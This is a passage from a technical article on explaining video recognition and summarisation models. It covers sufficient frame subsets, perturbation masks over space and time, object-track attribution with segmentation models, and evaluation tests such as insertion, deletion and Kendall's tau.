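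A negative score is an average, so a frame that lowers the score in most contexts may raise it in others. The figure of four in eight is also specific to this network and dataset. TSN had fewer supporting frames than TRN in the clips it classified correctly.

### Searching for sets of frames that are enough

A list of frame scores doesn't show which frames would be enough together. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, proposed sufficient input subsets for that purpose. A sufficient input subset is a minimal set of features that keeps the model's output above a chosen threshold when a neutral value replaces everything else. Carter and colleagues tested the idea on text, DNA sequences and images, and Wijayasingha extended it to video in the October 2026 preprint on sufficient frame subsets. The search needs only the model's outputs and works backwards from the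 full clip:

1. Hide each frame in turn, and leave hidden the one whose absence keeps the probability of the class highest.
2. Repeat this with the remaining frames until only one is left. The order of removal ranks the frames from least to most decisive.
3. Start again from the frame that survived longest and restore the others in reverse order of removal, until the frames on show meet the sufficiency criterion. These frames are the first subset.
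4. Hide that subset for good and run steps 1 to 3 on the remaining frames to find another subset that shares no frame with it.
5. Stop when all the remaining frames together no longer meet the criterion.

The criterion limits the relative drop in probability. If $\Phi(V)_c$ is the probability of class $c$ for the full video and $\Phi(V_S)_c$ the probability when only the frames in $S$ remain, then $S$ is sufficient when

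$$\frac{\Phi(V)_c - \Phi(V_S)_c}{\Phi(V)_c} \le \tau.$$

Wijayasingha mostly used $\tau = 0.1$, which requires a subset to keep at least 90% of the clip's original probability. A clip with a probability of 0.90 then needs a subset that gives at least 0.81, and a clip with a probability of 0.30 needs one that gives at least 0.27. Carter and colleagues used a fixed threshold instead. With a threshold of 0.7, the clip at 0.30 would have no explanation. But the relative criterion depends on the probability of only one class. If a subset gave the correct class 0.27 and another class 0.40, it would count as sufficient even though the predicted label had changed.

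The method replaces each hidden frame with a copy of the nearest earlier visible frame, or of the nearest later one if no earlier frame is visible. If only frames 3 and 11 of a 16-frame clip remain, frame 3 fills the first ten positions and frame 11 the last six. If only one frame remains, the whole clip becomes a still picture. Wijayasingha chose this fill because it changed the models' outputs less than black frames, average frames or interpolation did.

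In the earlier example of the dunk and its replay, the search separates two cases that get the same Shapley values. If either fragment alone is enough, the search finds one, hides it and then finds the other, which gives two subsets, {A} and {B}. If the model needs both, the search returns the single subset {A, B}. Carter and colleagues show that the search makes this distinction more generally, for functions that behave like a logical "or" or "and" over groups of features.

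Carter and colleagues advise continuing to remove features, in this case frames, even after the probability falls too low. The probability can recover as more are removed, and a search that stopped early would miss the smaller subset. Price and Damen's distracting frames are one reason to expect such recoveries in video.

The search guarantees that hiding any one frame of a subset makes the rest of it insufficient, and that hiding all the subsets together brings the model's score below the threshold. It may not find the smallest possible subset, because it follows only one path of removals. It can also miss subsets, because it stops when the leftover frames fail as a group, even though three of them might be enough without a fourth that lowers the score.

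Wijayasingha reports that a 16-frame video takes 135 runs of the model. This covers one pass of removals, with 16 runs to choose the first frame, 15 to choose the next, and so on down to 2. Searching for more subsets takes more passes. If each subset has three frames, three passes take 135, 90 and 54 runs, or 279 in total. This is still far fewer than the 65,536 masks that exact Shapley values would require, but the number of runs per pass grows with the square of the number of frames, reaching 2,079 for 64 frames. *How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?* (Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano, 2024) speeds up a similar search on images by removing whole groups of pixels first, then splitting what remains into finer groups. A video version could begin with blocks of neighbouring frames.

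### How well the subsets performed

Wijayasingha tested the method on two convolutional networks, MC3-18 and R3D-18, with clips from UCF101, and on two transformers, V-JEPA 2 and TimeSformer, with six clips from each class of Something-Something v2. One experiment used an insertion test to compare the frame ranking from the first pass with rankings from other methods. The test reveals the frames in ranked order, records the probability of the predicted class after each one, and takes the area under the resulting curve. A high value means the probability rose early.

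| Network and dataset | Backward selection | Random order | Sampled Shapley values | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC3-18, UCF101 | 0.764 | 0.657 | 0.657 | 0.737 | 0.709 |
| R3D-18, UCF101 | 0.699 | 0.556 | 0.555 | 0.543 | 0.597 |
| V-JEPA 2, Something-Something v2 | 0.783 | 0.572 | 0.573 | 0.511 | 0.591 |
| TimeSformer, Something-Something v2 | 0.657 | 0.460 | 0.463 | 0.410 | 0.477 |

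Backward selection came first every time on the insertion test, but the test heavily favours it. At each step the method keeps the set of frames that gives the highest probability, and the test then averages the probability over those same sets, so the method greedily optimises almost exactly what the test measures. The result confirms that the greedy search works, and the method is useful for raising the probability with only a few frames. But the result doesn't show that the ranking better explains what the model relies on when it receives the whole clip.

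The sampled Shapley values scored almost the same as a random order. This may be partly because Shapley values were not designed for this test. Two near-identical frames get similar scores and end up next to each other in the ranking, so revealing the second adds little to the probability. Such a ranking should still usually place informative frames ahead of irrelevant ones. Wijayasingha also tried putting the most representative frames first, using features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, without using the classifier. This ordering scored slightly higher than the Shapley values on all four networks. The simplest explanation is that the Shapley estimates were mostly noise, perhaps because the sample was too small. Price and Damen's exact values, computed without any fill, had ranked frames better than both gradient methods in their own test. The two results don't contradict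 each other, and Wijayasingha's is poor evidence against Shapley values in general.

For MC3-18 with $\tau = 0.1$, the subsets contained 1.1 frames on average, and the network's accuracy on them was 0.84, compared with 0.85 on all 16 frames. A single frame repeated sixteen times was therefore enough for this network to name the action in most UCF101 clips. MC3-18 may still use motion as additional evidence when it is available.

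Some of the other figures in the preprint are not reliable enough to use. In the table that measures how well the subsets preserve the prediction, the rows for V-JEPA 2 and TimeSformer are identical to four decimal places for every method. Two different networks would not produce identical results, so at least one row is probably a copying error. The average subset sizes for R3D-18 and V-JEPA 2 also match at all six values of $\tau$, falling from 4.8 frames to 2.5, even though the networks and datasets differ. Readers cannot tell from the preprint which figures are correct.

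Wijayasingha also reports that networks with more sufficient subsets tend to be more accurate. V-JEPA 2 had 3.6 subsets per clip and an accuracy of 0.67, while TimeSformer had 1.9 subsets and an accuracy of 0.48. But V-JEPA 2 received 16 frames and TimeSformer only 8, so V-JEPA 2 had more room for subsets that don't overlap. The evidence from images is much stronger. Kawano and colleagues counted the separate sufficient regions in 50,000 photographs for one classifier. Its accuracy was 54 per cent on photographs with one such region, 81 per cent with two, and 94 per cent with ten or more. Across a range of image classifiers, those that averaged more sufficient regions were also more accurate.

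A sufficient subset need not look like good evidence to a person. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, used backward selection to keep only 5 per cent of the pixels in small photographs. Image classifiers labelled these remnants as accurately as the full pictures and with slightly more confidence, although people could not make out what they showed. One network classified its own remnants with 94.8 per cent accuracy, but a separately trained network of the same design managed only 25.8 per cent on them. Whole frames are easier for people to interpret than scattered pixels, but subsets of frames also transfer imperfectly between networks. In Wijayasingha's test on UCF101, accuracy fell only modestly when R3D-18 received the subsets found for MC3-18, and considerably more in the other direction. A sufficient subset therefore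 describes one network's behaviour and can't serve as a general summary of the clip.

### A pretended action

Sufficient subsets are perhaps most useful for diagnosing errors, because the search can run for any class, not just the one the model predicted. In one Something-Something clip, a person puts an object into a backpack and then takes it out. The correct label is "pretending to put something into something", but V-JEPA 2 predicted "stuffing something into something".

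Wijayasingha searched for subsets that supported each label. The subsets for "stuffing" came mainly from early in the clip, when the object goes in. The subset for "pretending" included frame 11, where the person takes the object back. When the model received only that subset, its probability for "pretending" rose from 0.09 to 0.91.

To see whether this was typical, Wijayasingha sorted subsets from several clips by hand. Those for "pretending" covered the approach, the placing of the object and its removal. Those for "stuffing" fell into two groups, one with later frames and one without. Wijayasingha concludes that the model has learned to recognise "stuffing" from early frames alone, and so does not account for what happens afterwards.

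The jump to 0.91 suggests a slightly different explanation. Frame 11 was already in the full clip, and the model's output changed sharply once other frames were removed. The model could evidently use the later evidence, but the rest of the clip outweighed it. The same happened in Price and Damen's clip of the cable, where the frames that supported both classes outweighed the one that distinguished them. The two explanations call for different fixes. A model that cannot recognise the removal of an object needs to learn it, perhaps from more examples, while a model that gives the removal too little weight might need training clips that differ only in how they end.

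Neither explanation is secure, because the altered clip also repeats some of the remaining frames. If frame 11 was the last frame in the subset, the fill repeated it until the end, so it took up six of the sixteen positions instead of one. The higher probability could partly reflect that extra time. The search also tries many combinations and keeps those that favour the chosen class, so it might find a convincing subset for a wrong label too. Running the same search for an unrelated class would test this. If the probability of that class also rose to about 0.9, the result for "pretending" would be much weaker evidence.

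Another of Wijayasingha's examples had a far weaker effect. V-JEPA 2 misclassified a clip of a coin moving across a table, and keeping only the subset for the correct class raised that class's probability from 0.22 to 0.27. On UCF101, MC3-18 recognised only 20 per cent of the "handstand walking" clips and labelled nearly 30 per cent of the rest "handstand pushup". This confusion is easier to understand, because most of the model's subsets contained one frame and a still picture of a person upside down fits either action.

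### Choosing between a ranking and a set

Suppose a user wants to know why a model labelled a clip "basketball dunk". Scoring the frames ranks every one of them, shows which counted against the label, and lets the user compare the label with a rival such as "volleyball spiking". But the three highest-ranked frames may all show the same moment, and the model might not make the same prediction from them alone. Carter and colleagues observed the second problem in models that rate beer reviews. When they kept only the words that LIME or Integrated Gradients scored highest, using as many words as in their own subsets, the model's output often fell well below the threshold.

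A collection of sufficient subsets is better for checking whether several parts of the video could each support the prediction independently. If one subset shows the ball in the rim and another shows the players celebrating, removing either moment may not change the label. But a frame that appears in none of the subsets could be irrelevant, redundant or harmful.

The choice of frames in a subset can also be arbitrary. When hiding either of two frames has the same effect, the search may choose between them simply by their order in the program. In Carter and colleagues' later study of image classifiers, the pixels selected for one network gathered along the bottom border of the pictures because of how the search broke ties. In video, near-identical neighbouring frames make ties or near-ties common. A user who sees frame 7 in a subset should therefore try replacing it with frame 6 or 8 before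 concluding that the exact moment matters. Wijayasingha's *MoCKEFA* tries to reduce this problem by grouping frames that share a feature essential to the model's decision and giving the attribution to one keyframe from each group.

Sometimes a model does not rely on any small set of frames. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) examines models that estimate how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. Two frames define this quantity, one with the heart's main chamber at its fullest and one at its emptiest. Removing both from a 32-frame clip did not affect the model, because the other 30 frames were enough. The attribution map gave those two frames 0.985 times what they would have received from an even spread over the clip, but it located the heart chamber within the picture at several times the rate expected by chance.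 The flat scores across frames agree with the removal experiment, though a doctor might mistake them for a failure of the explanation.

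## Which regions and objects did the model rely on?

The heart model didn't rely on any particular frames, but its attribution map highlighted one region of the picture. Scoring regions requires dividing the video into units that extend over space as well as time. Four kinds of unit are common. All the pixels in a unit share one score, so each kind limits what an explanation can show.

| Unit | What it contains | What it tends to miss |
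|---|---|---|
| Cell of a 3D grid | A fixed block of the picture during a fixed stretch of time | An object that moves from cell to cell |
| 3D superpixel | Nearby pixels of similar colour, across frames | An object with several colours, or one that matches its background |
| Flow-carried patch | A rectangle that follows the estimated motion from the first frame | Anything that appears after the first frame |
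| Object track | All the pixels that a segmentation model assigns to one object | Parts of the object, and the moment when it mattered |

### What each way of cutting shows and hides

Gaya-Morey and colleagues' video version of RISE divides the picture into a 7 by 7 grid and the clip into four stretches of time, which makes 196 cells. In a 16-frame clip, each cell covers 1/49 of the picture for four frames.

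Suppose the basketball flies through a different cell in each of the four stretches, and the probability of "basketball dunk" falls from 0.90 to 0.55 only if the ball is hidden throughout the clip. Hiding one cell leaves the ball visible in twelve of the sixteen frames, so a test that hides one cell at a time scores all four cells zero. Hiding half the cells at random works better, because all four are hidden together in one copy out of sixteen. Each cell's Shapley value is 0.09, a quarter of the total drop. Hiding the ball's whole track removes it from all sixteen frames, so the track gets the full 0.35.

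The grid does better if the model relies on the ball only in the last four frames, as it drops through the rim. One cell then gets 0.35 and the other three get zero, which shows when the ball mattered. The object track still gets 0.35, but that score doesn't show that the ball's flight was irrelevant.

Superpixels follow the content more closely than a grid does. The usual algorithm, simple linear iterative clustering (SLIC), groups pixels by colour and position, and in video also by time. A compactness setting determines how much colour counts relative to distance. An orange ball may get its own superpixel against blue seats, but may share one with a wooden floor because the colours are similar.

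Gaya-Morey and colleagues like superpixels because they tend to take in whole objects or evenly coloured areas. Paiva, Teixeira and Teichrieb, in *Here comes the SAM*, object that the SLIC superpixel algorithm uses only colour and position, so it can miss the boundaries of objects in complex scenes, especially when the light changes or things move. These views are compatible, because SLIC is better suited to an evenly coloured object, such as a plain grey sofa, than to a moving, patterned one, such as a dancer in a striped shirt.

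### Patches that follow the motion

Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks*, adapt the sliding patch to moving objects. They use optical flow, an estimate of how far each point in the picture shifts from one frame to the next, and build their masks in five steps:

1. Place anchor points at equal distances over the first frame. In UCF101 clips of 112 by 112 pixels, a spacing of 8 pixels gives 196 anchors.
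2. Centre a rectangle on each anchor. At 16 by 16 pixels, it covers 2 per cent of the frame.
3. Shift each anchor by the estimated motion and place its rectangle in the next frame.
4. Continue to the last frame. If an anchor leaves the picture, its mask hides nothing from then on.
5. Combine the resulting tube of rectangles with the tubes whose anchors moved most similarly, and hide them all together.

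The last step is there because a single rectangle rarely covers a whole person. To compare anchors $i$ and $j$, Uchiyama and colleagues list the shifts of each between successive frames, as vectors $u_i$ and $u_j$, and compute the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\mathrm{Co}(i,j) = \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert}.$$

The experiments combined each tube with three others, so one altered copy hid up to 8 per cent of a frame. Because the formula ignores position, two players running in the same direction can end up in the same mask, even from opposite ends of the court. On a still background the shifts are close to zero, so their direction is mostly estimation error. Combining tubes improved the method's test scores only slightly, by at most 0.019 across six pairs of network and dataset.

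The final map adds up the masks, each multiplied by the output it produced:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\Omega_i \odot V)\,\Omega_i,$$

where $V$ is the video and $\Omega_i$ is 1 at visible pixels and 0 at hidden ones. This resembles the rule in RISE, but RISE also corrects for how often a pixel stays visible. Without that correction, a pixel that no mask ever hides collects the output of every copy.

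Suppose the model outputs 0.5 for the 16 of 196 masks that hide the ball and 0.9 for the rest. The ball then scores 0.83, and a patch of the crowd hidden by 16 other masks scores 0.79. A pixel that no mask hides scores 0.87, the highest value in the map, even though no altered copy tested the effect of hiding it. Dividing each pixel's total by the number of masks that leave it visible would give the untested pixel about the same score as the crowd patch.

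Ordinary footage is likely to contain untested pixels, because every anchor starts in the first frame. When the camera pans, the patches drift towards one edge, and the new scenery that enters at the other edge has no patches. A player who runs in late may not have one either.

Cuts cause a different error because optical flow is then computed between two unrelated pictures. A patch that followed the ball before the cut may land on a spectator after it, so the ball and the spectator share a single score. Placing new anchors at the start of each shot would avoid this. Fast motion can also make the flow estimate fail. The patch then stays on the floor while the ball remains visible, so the ball appears unimportant. Gaya-Morey and colleagues criticise flow-based masks for these failures. They were promoting a rival method, a patch with a fixed extent in time, which beat the flow-based masks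 on some tests but not others.

### A faster version that needs gradients

Each explanation with 196 anchors requires 196 runs of the model. Uchiyama and colleagues also considered a more careful way to fill the patch, using random values drawn from a normal distribution fitted to the area around it and averaging the model's output over several draws. Ten draws per mask would increase the number of runs to 1,960.

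They reduce the cost with a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the model as a linear function near the original video $x$. For an altered copy $\tilde{x}$,

$$f(\tilde{x}) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x) \cdot (\tilde{x} - x).$$

One forward pass through the network gives $f(x)$, and one backward pass gives the gradient $\nabla f(x)$. Each mask then needs only some arithmetic. The random fills also no longer add computation, because averaging a linear function over many fills gives the same result as applying it once to the average fill. On R3D, a 3D convolutional network, the time per explanation fell from 0.73 to 0.30 seconds.

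The faster version needs the gradient, so it doesn't work on a black box. It also estimates the effect of hiding a patch, which is a large change, from the effect of tiny changes. Suppose the output is a probability $p$ from a softmax layer, which turns raw class scores into probabilities. The slope of $p$ with respect to its own raw score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.999. So when the model is confident, the approximation can predict almost no drop in $p$ even if removing the ball would make $p$ fall sharply. The ranking of the patches may stay the same, since the same factor shrinks all their scores.

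### Searching for a small region that is enough

Extremal perturbation searches for the shape of the important region instead of using patches whose shape was chosen in advance. It looks for a small set of pixels that keeps the probability of a class high when all the others are blurred. The method was originally designed for images. Li and colleagues extended it to video in 2020, and *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) revised it and tested it on more data.

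Let the mask $M$ hold a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel of every frame, with 1 for pixels to keep, and let $\Phi_c(M \otimes X)$ be the probability of class $c$ after the blurring. The simplest objective charges a price $\lambda$ for each pixel kept:

$$\min_M\; \lambda\lVert M\rVert_1 - \Phi_c(M \otimes X).$$

This is hard to balance, because a high price favours keeping nothing and a low one favours keeping everything. Li and colleagues therefore fix the share $v$ of pixels to keep. For a video with $T$ frames of $H$ by $W$ pixels, they look for

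$$M_v = \underset{\lVert M\rVert_1 = vTHW}{\arg\max}\; \Phi_c(M \otimes X).$$

They then take the smallest $v$ for which the probability exceeds a chosen level. Gradient descent cannot easily enforce an exact area, so a penalty takes the place of the constraint. It sorts all the mask values from largest to smallest and compares them with a template $r_v$, which has ones in the first $vTHW$ places and zeros after that:

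$$L_S^v(M) = \lVert \mathrm{vecsort}(M) - r_v \rVert^2.$$

With five pixels and $v = 0.4$, the template is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0). A mask with the sorted values 0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 has a penalty of 0.15. The penalty is zero only if the mask has exactly two ones and three zeros. It controls the total area but not where the ones go, so the search can put most of the area in a few frames.

That freedom led to poor masks. In the 2020 experiments, masks without smoothing over time often favoured the first and last frames in one network and the first frames in another. Scattered fragments can also act as an adversarial input, which gets a high score because of quirks in the network and may preserve little real evidence.

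Penalising every difference between successive frames would push the mask towards the same shape throughout the clip. Li and colleagues wanted it to follow changes, so they average the mask over small ellipsoids in space and time and apply the sorting penalty to the averages:

$$L_K^v(M) = L_S^{\beta v}(M * K).$$

Here $M * K$ is the averaged mask and $\beta$ corrects for its different size. A solid tube of ones contains many ellipsoids with an average near 1, but an isolated speck contains none. The complete search minimises

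$$\lambda_1 L_S^v(M) + \lambda_2 L_K^v(M) - \Phi_c(M \otimes X).$$

To test whether smoothing helped, Li and colleagues attached background footage to parts of action clips and recorded how often the highest-scoring frame fell within the action. For R(2+1)D, a convolutional network, this happened 34 per cent of the time without smoothing and 47 per cent with the new term. A Gaussian blur over time reached 46 per cent, so nearly all of the gain on this test came from smoothing in general rather than from the ellipsoids.

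The smoothness term suits evidence that lasts for several frames and moves gradually, such as a person on a skateboard. If a model relied on a camera flash or a single frame of contact, the term would still favour a smooth map, which would overstate how long the evidence lasted.

### The backboard, and what the search requires

In the 2021 paper, Li and colleagues computed masks that kept 5, 10, 15 and 20 per cent of the pixels, added them together and blurred the sum into a heat map. Keeping just 5 per cent, about the area of a 25-by-25-pixel square in a 112-by-112-pixel frame, could keep the probability high. In UCF101 basketball clips, the most decisive region could be the backboard rather than the players.

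Li and colleagues connect this result with earlier findings that networks exploit the scenery in a dataset. However, their search finds regions that are sufficient for the model's prediction but may not be necessary, so the players might also have been sufficient. Blurring only the backboard would test whether they were.

The 2020 experiments also compared networks. R(2+1)D needed an average of 17 per cent of the pixels to maintain its output on UCF101 clips, while a recurrent network called VGG16LSTM needed 28 per cent. On kitchen videos with objects to identify, the figures were 6 and 16 per cent. VGG16LSTM's larger areas are consistent with the longer temporal masks that Mänttäri and colleagues found for their recurrent network. Li and colleagues suggest that VGG16LSTM, which first summarises each frame separately, gets almost no signal from a frame with too little left visible.

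Both papers describe the method as model-agnostic, and it works on convolutional and recurrent networks without changes to their layers. But it isn't strictly black-box, because the search uses the model's gradients. In the 2021 experiments, the masks had 16 by 16 adjustable values per frame, or 4,096 for a 16-frame clip. A user who can only query the model could estimate the gradient by changing one value at a time, but each step of the search would take about 4,000 runs.

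### Filtering the mask by frequency

Masks from this search can still flicker. *Gradient Frequency Modulation for Visually Explaining Video Understanding Models* (Lin, Bao and colleagues, 2021) filters the gradient before each update. A discrete cosine transform rewrites the gradient as a sum of waves across the width, height and length of the clip. Slow waves carry broad shapes, and fast waves carry edges, texture and noise. The method keeps only a chosen share of the slowest and fastest waves and converts them back into an update for the mask. Since the transform is linear, filtering every update has the same effect as filtering the mask.

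The resulting maps stay on the person or object more steadily, but Lin and colleagues acknowledge that filtering can make them less faithful to the model. In one of their examples, the network gave the correct class a probability of 1.0 on the unfiltered explanation and 0.85 on the filtered one.

A related problem arises in kitchen videos, where the object to identify is missing from some frames. The filtered method still marks a region in every frame, and in one clip it highlighted a closet as well as the target cupboard. To measure steadiness, Lin and colleagues calculate how much of the explanation falls inside boxes that people drew around the actor or object. This gives high scores to explanations that look plausible, whether or not they are faithful to the network. Lin and colleagues note that networks can often recognise UCF101 actions without looking at the activity. A faithful map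 of such a network would sometimes fall outside the box.

### Object tracks from a segmentation model

Paiva and colleagues keep the LIME procedure for video but replace its superpixels with object tracks. These come from Segment Anything Model 2 (SAM 2), a neural network that outlines objects in pictures and follows them through video. The program first outlines whatever it can find in individual frames, starting from a grid of 64 by 64 points. It then links the outlines across frames, so each track covers one object or area over time. Many pixels may fall outside every outline, and Paiva and colleagues group these into one extra unit.

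Each altered copy blacks out about half of the units. After the usual linear fit, the display shows only the units with the largest coefficients. The classifier can still be a black box because the segmenter runs separately on the user's computer.

The paper uses the same letter for the number of tracks and the number of altered copies. If the two numbers were equal, the regression would have more coefficients than data points and no unique solution. The repeated letter is probably careless notation, because the procedure otherwise follows Gaya-Morey and colleagues, who used five copies per region.

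Segmenting a 300-frame video often took several hours on a powerful consumer graphics card, so Paiva and colleagues skipped every other frame and used the smallest version of SAM 2.1. They tested the explanations on 30 Kinetics-400 videos that three networks had all classified correctly. Better explanations score higher on the insertion test and lower on the deletion test.

| Test and unit | TANet | TPN | TimeSformer |
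|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, object tracks | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Insertion, SLIC superpixels | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Deletion, object tracks | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Deletion, SLIC superpixels | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

Object tracks tied with SLIC in one comparison and did worse in the other five, yet the paper claims that better segmentation leads to more faithful explanations. Paiva and colleagues argue that the tests favour small fragments over whole objects. The argument has some merit, because a track includes every pixel of a dancer, whether or not the network uses it, and explanations score better on both tests when they concentrate the important pixels in a small area. But this only weakens the evidence against object tracks. The remaining evidence for them is a set of examples in which they look more sensible to people.

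In one of these examples, a tap-dancing video, the SLIC explanation highlights only the dancer's shoes, while the object explanation highlights the whole dancer. Paiva and colleagues consider the second more faithful because tap dancing involves the whole body, but the network may well rely on the shoes anyway. An easy test would be to hide the shoes alone, then hide the rest of the dancer and leave the shoes visible. If the first change lowered the probability as much as hiding everything, and the second barely lowered it, the SLIC explanation would be the better one.

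Object tracks can also come from other segmenters, such as Video K-Net, which researchers have used to explain video summarisers.

### Removing an object from the scene

Blacking out a dancer leaves a dancer-shaped hole, and that shape may itself give the model information. Video editing programs can instead replace the object with generated background, a technique called inpainting. This would let an experimenter compare the original clip with one that looks as if the object had never been there.

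However, objects also affect their surroundings. *VOID* (2026), a paper on video editing, reports that existing removal methods can fill in the background and correct shadows and reflections, but give implausible results when the object collides with something. Its own system also edits the object's physical effects, so when it removes the middle blocks from a row of dominoes in one demonstration, the last block no longer falls. *BeyondMasks* (2026) found that current removal models systematically leave such effects behind, even when the area the object occupied looks right. Most earlier benchmarks checked only that area.

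A more realistic edit does not always give a better attribution. If an editor removes the basketball from a video of a dunk but leaves the net swinging, a classifier may still recognise the dunk from the net, and a low score for the ball's pixels would be correct. If the editor also stills the net and changes the players' movements, the classifier's output may drop much further, but that drop reflects all the changes, so it is not a score for the ball's pixels. The first edit tests whether the model needs to see the ball, while the second tests how it would classify the scene if there had been no ball, which is also useful to know.

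### When the track is wrong

An object score depends on both the model under study and the segmenter. If the segmenter's outline of the ball includes the player's hands, the ball's score also includes the effect of the hands. If the outline is too tight, a rim of orange pixels stays visible and may be enough for recognition.

Gaps in a track can be worse. Suppose the ball is visible in all 16 frames, but the segmenter tracks it only through the first 12. If the classifier needs just one frame showing the ball, hiding the track won't change the prediction, so the ball scores zero even though the prediction depends on it. The same thing can happen if the segmenter treats the ball before and after a cut as two objects, because hiding one still leaves the other visible.

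Paiva and colleagues observed such failures, which they call cluster collapse, during rapid camera movement or abrupt scene changes. Tracks broke up or stopped following meaningful objects. They suggest counting the units in each frame and segmenting again when the count shows a collapse. A user can also play back the video with only the top-scoring track hidden. If the object is still visible anywhere, its score is unreliable.

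### When did the object matter?

A track that runs through the whole clip gives the object a single score, which doesn't show when the object mattered. Cutting each track into shorter pieces adds that information but increases the number of units to score. Ten objects with four pieces each make 40 units, which raises the number of possible masks from 1,024 to about a trillion. A sample of five masked copies per unit would still need only 200 runs of the model.

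The user can make fewer altered copies, 14 in total, by hiding each of the ten objects in turn, choosing the one with the largest effect, and then hiding that object during each of four stretches in turn. This works well if the object matters at a single moment, as when the ball drops through the rim. If seeing the object at any one of several moments would be enough for the model's prediction, all four stretches score zero, and the user has to hide the object during several stretches at once.

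Gaya-Morey had earlier used a related shortcut on grids, scoring places and times separately and then merging the results. This takes far fewer units than a full grid, but the explanations get worse the more the content changes over time. Separate scores can show that the left side of the picture and the last second both mattered, but not that the left side mattered during the last second.

### Relations, parts and background

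Many actions consist of a relation between objects. In the clip of two objects moving past each other, hiding either object destroys the relation, so both could get high scores. A network that recognised the pair but ignored their movement could produce the same scores.

Testing objects in pairs gives more information. With the rest of the video visible, let $u_{11}$ be the output when both objects are visible, $u_{10}$ and $u_{01}$ the outputs when only one is, and $u_{00}$ the output when both are hidden. Their interaction is

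$$I = u_{11} - u_{10} - u_{01} + u_{00}.$$

If a model outputs 0.9 with both the ball and the rim and 0.1 otherwise, the interaction is 0.8. If either object alone is enough for 0.9, it is −0.8, and if their effects add up, it is zero. A positive value shows that the objects' combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects, but it doesn't show whether the model uses their distance, their contact or the order in which they appear. Finding that out requires an edit that keeps both objects in view and changes the relation between them, such as moving the ball so that it passes beside the rim.

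The opposite problem arises when the units are too large to isolate the part that matters. If the smallest unit is a whole dancer, no combination of scores can single out the shoes. A user can divide the most important object further and repeat the test, but must first suspect that a part matters.

The background is harder to divide because much of it has no clear outline. Under Paiva and colleagues' procedure, the court floor, the lighting and a blurred crowd may all end up in the extra unit for leftover pixels. A high score for that unit could mean that the network recognises basketball from the court, but would not show which feature of the court was responsible. A grid or superpixels would be more useful for the background. In a cricket clip that Gaya-Morey and colleagues examined, several methods gave the highest scores to the wicket, which lay outside the box around the bowler.

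Camera movement affects almost every pixel, so hiding one object at a time doesn't remove it. A network might recognise skiing partly from the way the whole picture shakes. To measure the effect of that shake, an experimenter would have to stabilise the footage or add the same shake to another clip.

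## What do fragment and object explanations show about a video summariser?

One number can describe the effect of hiding the ball in a dunk clip, but hiding one shot can change hundreds of the frame scores that a video summariser returns. Explaining a summariser by perturbation therefore means choosing how to reduce these changes to one score per part. *An Integrated Framework for Multi-Granular Explanation of Video Summarization* (Tsigos, Apostolidis and Mezaris, 2024) explains a summariser called CA-SUM by fragments and by objects. It uses one measure of change to compute the scores and another to test them, so its results show how much this choice matters.

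The explanations are meant for video editors, who check automatic summaries before publication. The summariser, CA-SUM, takes two frames from each second of video. GoogLeNet, an image network, converts each frame into a list of features. An attention mechanism then relates the frames to one another, and a final network gives each frame an importance score. The three fragments with the highest scores make up the summary.

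### Scoring the fragments

The black-box version of the method adapts LIME to whole fragments:

1. TransNetV2, a network that detects shot changes, cuts the video into shots.
2. If this gives fewer than ten fragments, another program divides them further wherever the camera's behaviour changes, for example when it starts to pan.
3. The method hides some of the fragments by replacing their frames with black ones, and runs CA-SUM on the result. It does this 20,000 times.
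4. A linear regression predicts the importance scores from the masks.
5. The three fragments with the highest coefficients form the explanation.

Sampling error should be small for videos with few fragments. With ten fragments, there are only 1,024 possible masks, so 20,000 runs use each one about twenty times. For videos with up to 14 fragments, running every mask once would take fewer than 20,000 runs.

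The paper is less clear about what the regression predicts. In the preprint, it is the average of all frame scores in the altered video, which gives one number per mask. In the journal version, Tsigos and colleagues instead average the scores within each fragment, which gives several numbers per mask. They don't explain how these lead to a single coefficient for each fragment.

Tsigos and colleagues compare LIME with a method that looks inside the model, which Apostolidis, Balaouras and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining video summarization based on the focus of attention*, had developed for CA-SUM. For a video of $T$ frames, the attention mechanism computes a table of $T$ by $T$ weights, in which $a_{ij}$ is the weight of frame $j$ in the new representation of frame $i$. The explanation uses only the diagonal, the weight of each frame in its own representation. The score of fragment $k$,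 with the set of frames $F_k$, is the average

$$s_k = \frac{1}{|F_k|}\sum_{i \in F_k} a_{ii}.$$

This takes one run of the summariser and no altered videos. But it needs access to the attention weights, and it doesn't apply to summarisers without an attention mechanism, such as some recurrent networks.

### Scoring the objects

The object stage examines three fragments, either the ones the fragment explanation picked out or the ones in the summary. In each fragment, the frame with the highest importance score becomes the keyframe. Video K-Net then outlines the contents of every frame and tracks them through the fragment. It labels background areas, such as a yard, and separate things, such as a truck, so both can receive scores.

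The method makes 2,000 altered copies of the fragment by blacking out various combinations of the keyframe's objects throughout it. A regression then predicts the average importance of the fragment's frames. The final display colours the objects with the highest coefficients green and those with the lowest red.

Tsigos and colleagues use fewer copies here because a keyframe usually contains only a few objects. Six objects, for example, have only 64 possible masks. Anything absent from the keyframe gets no score, even if it appears a second later. The method also hides an object in only one fragment at a time. If the same truck appears in five shots, its score reflects the effect of hiding it in one while it stays visible in the other four.

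### Comparing two rankings

To test the explanations, Tsigos and colleagues hide a fragment or object and compare the frame scores before and after with Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings. For every pair of frames, one checks whether the frame with the higher score still has the higher score after the masking. If $C$ pairs keep their order and $D$ pairs reverse it, and there are no ties,

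$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

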